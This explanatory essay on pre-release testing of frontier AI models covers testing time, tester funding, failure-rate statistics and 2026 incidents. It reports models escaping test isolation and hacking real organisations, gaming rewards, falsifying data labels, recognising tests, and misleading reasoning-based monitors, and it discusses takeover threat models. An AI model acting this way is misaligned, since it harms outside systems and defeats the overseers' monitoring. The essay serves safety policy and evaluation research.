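A developer can build its filters early and test them on an older model. It can also install stronger safeguards than it expects to need, so that it doesn't have to build them in a hurry if a late test goes badly. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic planned to run its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways past its filters, on models that were already generally available. This saves time and limits how many people have access to a dangerous model. But testers still have to attack the final model and its filters together, because a more capable model might help an attacker find a way round the filter, or give a harmful answer in a form the filter does not recognise.

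One model can also need more than one such test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) continues the split between Fable and Mythos. Testing Fable's safeguards does not show whether Mythos is safe with its narrower group of users.

The safeguards can also hinder testing. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5. They could not readily tell whether the full model or a weaker one was answering, and on one programming benchmark the rate of fallback to the weaker model was 100%. Outside testers therefore need both the public version and the version without safeguards, and need to know which model produced each answer.

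The final round can be short for some models. If a new model is weaker than one the company has already assessed, testers can largely rely on a comparison between the two. Anthropic did something like this in July with Claude Opus 5, which it judged no more capable overall than Fable 5. Such comparisons take days, and the Forum estimates a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a dangerous level. The weakness of relying on a comparison is that two models with similar overall scores can differ in one narrow and dangerous field.

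### How long outside testers have had

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its testing time. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), Investing.com's summary of the story, says that the *Financial Times* drew on eight people familiar with the matter, and that staff and outside groups had recently had only days for their evaluations. The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, contrasts six months for GPT-4 with days for the newer o3. One tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* objected, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

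Two of the complaints in the story concern early testing. A former technical employee thought it was bad practice to test checkpoints that the company would later change. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. If so, the results probably applied to the final models too, but outsiders could not verify OpenAI's claim. The other complaint was that OpenAI had promised to test for misuse with specially trained versions of its models, which requires custom data and outside experts, but had done so only with older, less capable models. This is more a failure of elicitation than of timing, though a shorter schedule makes it more likely.

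OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation explains part of the difference in testing time, and testers were still inventing many of their methods when they tested GPT-4. A few days may be enough for automated tests of a modest upgrade, but experts need longer to probe a new ability and follow up anything odd they find.

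Testers' complaints were much the same a year later. In July 2026, some told Axios they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Their access was often poor as well. Several groups might share one connection to the model and quickly reach its cap on requests. Ten days of such access may allow only two or three days of useful testing.

Some testers may get no time with a model before its release. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic left UK AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time that September. Anthropic still used other outside testers. According to the Mythos 5.1 system card, an external testing partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the system card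 for the next version, in November, included a METR report on the model's capabilities.

The developer largely decides which outsiders take part and for how long. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with a company, and he attributed the short windows and limited access to this dependence. Anthropic's policy asks for public comments within 30 days when the company sends a risk report for full external review. But those reviewers assess the company's written analysis, and the policy requires such a review only in certain cases.

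### Paying for testers in advance

More time would help only if testers had enough staff and computers to use it. In the United States, the main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Institute for Progress estimated CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, which included a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The president's budget request for 2027 was $27 million, but officials prepared it before Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out. The institute estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of its assigned work and $84 million for all of it.

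Other estimates are similar or higher. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, calls for at least $100 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre with its own high-security computers, which would cost $67–155 million a year plus $155–275 million to set up. All three organisations want a larger CAISI, and their estimates depend heavily on how much work they give it. Even the highest annual figure is a tiny fraction of what companies spend on AI infrastructure.

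The Institute for Progress assumes that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including support costs. It adds 10% for other overheads, then a further 10% of that total for outside contracts and 8% for computing. On these assumptions, the $84 million would cover roughly $65 million for about 185 staff, $6 million for overheads, $7 million for contracts and $6 million for computing.

Most of those staff would have jobs besides testing new American models, such as writing standards and studying foreign ones. A rough calculation shows how much time the testing alone might take. Between 7 April and 9 November 2026, Anthropic announced at least five models or pairs of models: Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 with Fable 5, Opus 5, and the 5.1 and 5.2 versions of Mythos and Fable. If each had received 28 days of outside testing, as Heron does, one team would have been busy for 140 of those 216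 days. If two more developers had released models at the same pace, the total would have been 420 days, which would have kept two teams busy almost without a break.

Releases tend to bunch together, so a third team would be useful. If each team has 20 people, three teams would cost $21 million a year at the think tank's prices, and overheads, contracts and computing would bring the total to about $27 million. This would use up the entire 2027 budget request and leave nothing for writing the tests.

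The third team is the closest equivalent to the factories that vaccine makers equipped before they had trial results, because the government would be paying for capacity that it might not need in a given month. The money is at less risk than it was with vaccines, since unwanted doses are thrown away, while testers without a model to test can write new tasks, repair old ones or study how well their past predictions held up.

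Security clearances are another reason to hire early. Some tests, especially for nuclear and biological weapons, draw on classified information, and the Institute for Progress expects CAISI to develop these with the departments of energy and homeland security. Vetting a new employee for such work commonly takes months, which is longer than any testing window described so far. Sexton notes that private auditors would find it harder than a government agency to access classified material. For private firms to do this testing, the government would have to clear some of their staff well before it knew which models they would examine.

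Computing power may be a larger item than the 8% suggests. Testers told Axios that measuring security skills was becoming prohibitively expensive because longer and harder tasks need far more computation. Besides public funding, developers could help by lifting their request caps for testers. Heron's new servers are ready on day 150, but the public doesn't get access until day 187. In those 37 days, a developer that had built early would have spare machines for large test runs.

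Some test material is itself expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, his company would have to buy such flaws on the market, where they can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. At those prices, a set of 50 would cost $2.5–5 million, between a sixth and a third of CAISI's 2026 budget.

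Testers who buy flaws must also decide whether to tell the software's maker. If they do, the maker will fix the flaw and the task will lose much of its value, but if they keep quiet, everyone who uses the software remains exposed. One AI company suggested to Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but the test would involve computers whose owners had not agreed to take part.

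### Do early tests go out of date?

The Institute for Progress expects that tests, once built, can run for many years before they need major updates, so CAISI could hire most of its engineers at the start and later move them to other work. If the Institute is wrong, tests paid for in advance may be useless by the time the model arrives.

Mythos Preview saturated many of Anthropic's most objective tests within a single model generation. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the networking company Cisco, told Axios that there was "a crisis in benchmarking" and that uniformly high scores might mean companies were training on the questions. Cisco had just built a new internal benchmark because it had no good way to measure its own security models.

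The think tank's claim is stronger for other models. CAISI also examines foreign and open-weight models, and a test that is too easy for the best American model can still show how far behind the others are. Such a test can no longer show that a frontier model falls short of a dangerous level, but a perfect score is still a good reason to begin the slower expert tests at once.

The objection also applies to only part of the spending. Question sets and software flaws can lose their value within months. Secure computers, cleared staff, legal agreements, threat models and plans for human studies should last much longer, and they also take the longest to arrange. A government that paid only for a library of tests would probably have to pay again before long. It would do better to hire a permanent team with a yearly budget for replacing outdated tasks, and to let that team keep some tasks secret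 so that no developer could train on them.

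## How much can a short test rule out?

In the overlapped schedule, Heron's outside testers have only 14 days with the finished model. Suppose they run 3,000 tasks in which Heron could do something harmful, such as deleting a customer's files, and it never does. How much this should reassure the developer depends partly on the number of tasks and partly on how closely they resemble what happens after release.

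### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If testers see no failures, they conventionally set the upper limit on *p* at the value that would produce this result only 5% of the time, so they solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

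After 3,000 clean runs, Heron's failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. It may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that. If customers use Heron for 10 million similar tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 10,000 failures a day. The same arithmetic explains why vaccine trials with tens of thousands of volunteers missed side effects that appeared once the vaccines were widely used.

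To bring the limit down to 1 in 10 million, or about one failure a day, the testers would need 30 million clean runs. Over 14 days, that is 25 runs a second. This might be affordable for short questions, but if each run is an hour-long task, about 89,000 would have to run at once. Another model would have to grade the results, and it would make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one clean run in 1,000, people would have to check 30,000 false alarms. If it missed half of the real failures, the testers would need twice as many runs for the same limit.

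A test with too few runs can miss rare misbehavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo also ran Astra 20,000 times with a prompt that explained the harm inaccurate data would cause, and found no false labels. By the rule of three, the rate for that task and prompt is probably below 1 in 6,700.

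### Testing until the result looks safe

The rule of three applies only if the testers chose the number of runs in advance and counted every result. Medical researchers have long known that deciding when to stop based on the results can produce false findings. They usually call a difference between two treatments significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, showed that if they check the accumulating data repeatedly and stop at the first significant result, the chance of declaring a difference that doesn't exist rises from 5% to 8% with two looks, 14% with five, and 19% with ten. The chance rises because each look is another opportunity for a random fluctuation to appear significant. Five separate trials would give about a 23% chance of at least one such false result; the figure for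 five looks is lower because each look reuses the earlier data.

Group sequential designs correct for repeated looks at the data. Researchers decide in advance how many times they will look, and they require stronger evidence at each look than a single test would need. For five equally spaced looks, Pocock's threshold is 1.58% instead of 5%, which keeps the overall error rate at 5%. He applied it to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. This difference would have been significant in a single test at the 5% level, but it did not meet the stricter threshold, so Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

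*Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* explains that a later design by O'Brien and Fleming requires the strongest evidence at the earliest interim analyses, so a trial is less likely to stop on little data. The reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says researchers should write whichever design they use into the trial's protocol beforehand.

A developer can make the same mistake by testing, adjusting the model and testing again until it passes. Suppose Heron's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the developer requires 3,000 clean runs. Heron has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If it fails, the developer rewords its standing instructions, which doesn't change the failure rate, and tests again. Over five rounds, the chance of at least one pass is more than 20%. If the developer requires only 1,000 clean runs per round, the chance is 90%. Anyone who sees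 only the final round will think the model is safer than it is.

This is an easy mistake to make in good faith. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* observes that researchers who keep adding participants and re-testing often think this is a legitimate way to strengthen a study. A developer has even more reason to make the mistake, because it is supposed to fix a model that fails.

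A developer could use the medical solution by limiting itself to five rounds and requiring about 4,600 clean runs in each, which keeps the total chance of passing by luck at 5%. It should also publish the failed rounds and use new tasks each time, because training may remove the failures that testers found without removing their cause. OpenAI took a similar precaution when it tested Astra against known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

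Frequent checks are much less of a problem when the developer is looking for reasons to stop. The developer can check every hour for confirmed severe failures and halt the release after any one of them. More checks may cause more false alarms, but they do not give a dangerous model more chances to pass.

### Clean runs that are not independent

The arithmetic also assumes that every run is a random draw from everything customers will do. Test suites cover a much narrower range, and testers often run the same prompts many times.

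*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repetition and small changes of wording affect models' accuracy on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The Google researchers wrote 136 families of four closely related prompts and ran each prompt six times on 18 models. From the results, they estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four prompts in a family four times. The top five models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Small gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

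If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, its single-try score of 97.8% would have given it about a 70% chance of 16 correct answers. The actual figure was 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated on certain prompts. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and half from prompts that it failed only sometimes. Testers will miss many of the occasional failures if they try each prompt once, and will miss consistent failures on the omitted prompts if they repeat only a handful. In one family of four prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That prompt had 78 failures in 108 runs, while the other three together had 11 in 324.

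The researchers chose prompts that had already caused some model to fail, so these error rates are not typical of everyday use. The tasks were not safety tests, but the clustering matters for safety tests too. If Heron's 3,000 clean runs consist of 30 prompts repeated 100 times each, and failure depends mostly on the prompt, the testers have closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000. By the rule of three, they could then rule out only failure rates above 1 in 10.

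A single instruction can also change the rate greatly. UK AISI put GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Testers who used only the second version would have put the rate at 0.4% instead of 12%. Customers will write both kinds of instruction, and nobody will know in what proportions until after release.

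### Attackers and copied flaws

If a model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts, someone who tries 3,000 prompts at random has a 95% chance of making it misbehave at least once. Real attackers do better than this because they learn from each refusal and adjust their prompts.

OpenAI therefore reports some of its jailbreak results by the number of attempts the attacker gets. Its automated attackers can hold a conversation with the model and change their approach, and the model passes at *n* attempts only if all *n* fail. These results are more informative than an average refusal rate, but they apply only to attackers no better than the ones OpenAI used. OpenAI also ran these tests on the model alone, without the extra filters that customers encounter.

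An average of one failure a day does not show whether many failures could happen at once. Once one person finds an attack that works, others can copy it, so a published jailbreak can take a failure from almost unknown to common in a day. Vaccine side effects differ in this respect, because describing one online does not make it more common. Every copy of the model has the same weights, so the attack will usually work on all of them until the developer blocks it. Accidents can also happen in bursts. If an update to a popular program creates a situation that Heron handles badly, thousands of Heron agents could delete files in the same hour.

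Customers may not be able to avoid failures by switching to another company's model. Kelly and colleagues found 122 families of prompts in which at least two models failed, and in 83 of these, a single prompt accounted for at least half of the failed runs.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Testers can sometimes learn more from a test than whether the model passed. Models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal may get a harmful answer once in a million tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. They used it to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test in which none had occurred.

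The researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to draw out instructions for making it. In most of the experiments, they calculated directly how likely the model was to produce a particular harmful sentence, without having to wait for a harmful answer. They then took a small sample of prompts, fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities and extended it to much larger numbers of prompts. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution that statisticians use for extreme values.

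The line describes how the worst prompt's elicitation probability rises with the number of prompts. If *Q* is the probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, then −log *Q* falls as a power of *n*. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 succeeds once in 10⁸ tries, and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10⁴. Increasing the number of prompts tenfold has halved the exponent from 8 to 4. By the same pattern, the worst prompt in 10,000 would succeed once in 100 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 10. A tester who tried 1,000 of these prompts once each would almost certainly see none succeed, but a much larger group of users would soon find prompts that often do.

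When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings for this task, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. A developer can use forecasts this accurate to tell that a refusal will probably break down at scale, but they are much less useful for deciding whether to expect one failure a day or 100.

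The method also assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts and that attackers will not adapt. Jones and colleagues checked it on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. If Heron's testers ran 3,000 tasks and customers ran 10 million a day, the first day of deployment would be more than 3,000 times larger than the test. The experiments used Claude 3 and 3.5 models, which are now several generations old.

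OpenAI's forecast for GPT-6 Astra used more realistic tasks. The company took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work, kept each conversation up to the last step and had Astra continue from there, while another model simulated the software Astra was using. An automated monitor flagged 34 serious actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no cases at the highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 such case in 18,000 tasks, assuming the monitor would have recognised it. OpenAI considers the exercise more informative about internal use than about public release, because outside customers do different work.

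### When the model recognises the test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues at LASR Labs and UK AISI, 2026) measured whether 12 models could tell tests from real use. The team assembled 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model questions about them, such as whether the purpose was to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1.

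The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. On the other hand, the best performer, Claude Opus 4.6, is older than today's frontier models.

Without being asked, newer models raise the possibility that they are being tested. In Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Because Apollo had only three days with Astra and the rates of awareness were high, it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

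Realistic tasks reduce the problem but do not remove it. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. The original conversations came from a mixture of models, so OpenAI gives more weight to a different check, in which a judge model tried to pick the real conversation from a pair of one real and one simulated. The judge chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the simulation were perfect.

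Written reasoning can also understate how often a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic said in June that Mythos 5's awareness of evaluation was significant and "not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the company's earlier Mythos Preview, reports that analysis of the model's internal activity found signs of this suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from the main behaviour tests.

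A model that recognises a test can distort the result in either direction. It may behave better because it expects to be graded, or more recklessly because it believes that nothing it does will cause real harm. It may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. UK AISI's hacking exercises are hard to interpret for this reason. Astra often considered, correctly, that the exercise might be a simulation. If it attacks outside targets only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the test overstates the danger. However, UK AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

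More runs will not necessarily help. Suppose Heron recognises a random half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only 1,500 of the 3,000 clean runs are informative, and the limit on its failure rate doubles to 1 in 500. The testers could make up for this by running twice as many tests. But if Heron recognises every scenario that involves serious wrongdoing, they could run millions of those scenarios without learning how it would behave in a real one.

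In the October 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic declined to report full results for tests involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had shown clear signs of recognising all three scenarios, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations.

Testers can also exclude runs in which a model mentions the test. When OpenAI did this with its replayed tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement, although the method misses any awareness that does not appear in the text a model writes.

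### What 14 or 30 days can support

Short tests are most useful for showing that a danger exists. If Heron breaks into a well-defended computer once and the testers can confirm it, they can conclude that it has the ability without any statistics. Short tests are also useful for comparing two models on the same tasks. Claims that something will not happen are much harder to support, as the table shows.

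| Claim | After 14 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Heron can carry out a particular attack | Yes, if a test succeeds | Yes, and experts have longer to try |
| Heron fails less often than the last model on these tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Heron fails less than once in 100,000 short tasks like these | Yes, after 300,000 independent clean runs | Yes |
| Heron fails less than once in 10 million tasks like these | Only at 25 clean runs a second | Only at 12 clean runs a second |
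| These attackers could not break the safeguards in the time they had | Yes | Yes, for a longer attempt |
| No attacker can break the safeguards | No | No |
| Heron behaves just as well when it does not suspect a test | No, unless testers can rule out recognition | No, unless testers can rule out recognition |
| Heron causes no harm that takes months of use to develop | No | No |

The claims about failure rates apply only to the kinds of task in the test, and only if the grader catches the failures. A developer with 300,000 clean results from short customer-service conversations has good evidence about those conversations, but very little about an agent that spends a day working inside a bank's computer systems.

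At a fixed pace, extending the test from 14 days to 30 roughly doubles the number of runs, which halves the upper limit the test can place on the failure rate. The developer could achieve the same by doubling the number of machines. The extra 16 days are more valuable for work that has to happen in order, such as investigating a strange result, fixing its cause and testing the repaired model on new tasks. If an expert notices on day 12 that Heron behaves oddly when it loses access to a file, a 14-day test leaves about two days to find out why, while a 30-day test leaves about 18.

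## Can a model do harm before it is released?

A model can do harm during the 14 or 30 days of testing before its release. It is riskier to keep than an unused vaccine dose, which harms nobody while it sits in a warehouse. Someone can steal the model, it can damage computers inside or outside the company, and staff can use it to build its successor sooner. In 2026 several models did damage during tests, and there is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. The evidence on theft is mostly about how vulnerable the companies are to it.

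### Theft

If someone steals a closed model's weights, the model in effect becomes open-weight, even though nobody decided to release it. The company's filters run on its own servers, so they do not apply to a stolen copy. A thief can also take an unfinished model and train it further, because further training costs much less than pretraining.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that by early April, the company had decided its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and took some researchers off training. It also cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

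The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that a later push, during the autumn's training delay, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems. Many of these issues may have been minor, so the number is weak evidence of how close anyone came to stealing a model. But Anthropic had announced four more models or pairs of models between the earlier effort and this one.

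Running outside tests early adds little to the risk that a model's weights will be stolen, because outside testers mostly use the model through an interface and never hold its weights. The risk starts during pretraining, when the weights first become worth stealing, so good security has to be in place before training begins, much earlier than the tests or the release.

### Tests that reached real systems

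In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack computers. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and had tried to isolate the test environment from the internet. OpenAI says in its technical report that the models began to get around this isolation on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to solve their test tasks. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to the break-in on 20 July and disclosed the break-in on 21 July.

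The models had already done damage inside OpenAI. In late June they compromised an internal service that supplied software to research computers, and on 4 July they used it so heavily that it became unavailable. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that it didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but the models found another way out the next day.

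Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A rule requiring testing only before release would not have applied to it.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into another organisation's real systems. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the break-in. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. An overlapped schedule would test such unfinished versions more often.

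An outside company, Irregular, had built exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also set no limits on which systems Claude could attack, and in one exercise the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

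Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company, but treated the company as part of the exercise and continued. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it in the hour or so before the repository removed it. An unreleased research model stopped after identifying its target as real. This may have been chance, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic re-ran the episode from different points.

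Anthropic at first judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. It revised this view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. Anthropic had re-run parts of the Mythos 5 episode with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

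The company now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness in pursuing a task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. Its pre-release audit had not revealed misalignment this severe. In a later simulation of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result is hard to apply to real systems.

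A correct configuration would not have prevented every case. On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test for which testers had deliberately given it access. Other companies had incidents too. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) lists Google and Meta among the developers whose models got out of test environments that summer. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

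Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests had finished. A random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Even reviewing every transcript after the tests would have been too late for the organisations affected, so testers need monitoring that can stop a run in progress.

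Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own, while it built such a monitor. The monitor blocks an attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked external testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards to check the isolation before every evaluation, let the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for a way around it. It also asked them to tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no internet. UK AISI's exercises with GPT-6 Astra suggest that this kind of change in wording can help a great deal.

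For several weeks, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's new monitoring is designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and to pause the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time.

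A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the old transcripts, the live ones reliably caught the behaviour, but new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case. They had accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A monitor should therefore also check what a model does, such as which computers it contacts, without relying on the model's explanation.

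### Speeding up the next model

Staff can also use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and prepare data for the next one. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much this helps Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but is less sure how large the change is. Its estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and the main estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

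Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

Anthropic's policy defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, which said the company "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR reviewed the company's August risk report and agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

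Faster research makes test results go out of date sooner. If the pace of progress doubles, the ninefold yearly growth in the earlier example becomes 81-fold. The safety margin needed for month-long tests then rises from about 2.1 to 4.3 if the developer runs them every three months, and from about 3.6 to 13 if it runs them every six.

A model could also pass on its faults, for example by filtering training data badly or leaving a weakness in the computers that will hold its successor. This is more speculative than the speed-up, but it would be harder to fix, because the fault could remain after the company withdrew the model that caused it.

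### Should the main test come earlier?

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research no longer sees release as the main barrier because, as Axios quoted him, "a smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already". Some evaluators conclude that outside testing should happen during training instead of just before release. The incidents of 2026 support this view, even though the models involved were pursuing their assigned tasks and showed no sign of a larger plan.

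Checking a model during training also lets the developer undo the problems it finds. In February, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards. For instance, the model wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The company threw away three days of training, returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the tasks. If it had found the problem just before release, it would have had months of training to reconsider.

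Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that earlier tests, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

Some writers want the main barrier to come before internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a check at public release would come too late for an AI capable of seizing control, because the AI might already have built its successor. The essay also warns that holding models back from the public leaves society less prepared for what the companies have. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used METR's data to estimate that Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September.

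In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes a rule that would close much of this gap. A company could not use a model to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Releasing a version with safeguards would be enough, so Anthropic could use Mythos for research if Fable had been out for 90 days. Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous in the data centre, helping to build the next one.

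Patel's point is more convincing for monitoring than for biology filters. If determined outsiders can get past a model's biology filter, the company should not give them access to the model, but the flaw matters less inside the company, where researchers are not trying to make weapons. A monitor that cannot detect a customer building a weapon, however, is also unlikely to detect a model tampering with its successor.

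There is still a good case for keeping a check at release. Public release expands access from a company's own staff to millions of people, some of whom will try to misuse the model. Some safeguards also can't be tested until the product is ready. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were not yet good enough for them, a problem that tests of early checkpoints could easily have missed. Release is also easier for outsiders to see than internal use. Checks before training and internal use should therefore supplement the release check.

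### Anthropic's November measures

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation to slow and supervise frontier development and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own. Four of those steps made stages of the work sequential again.

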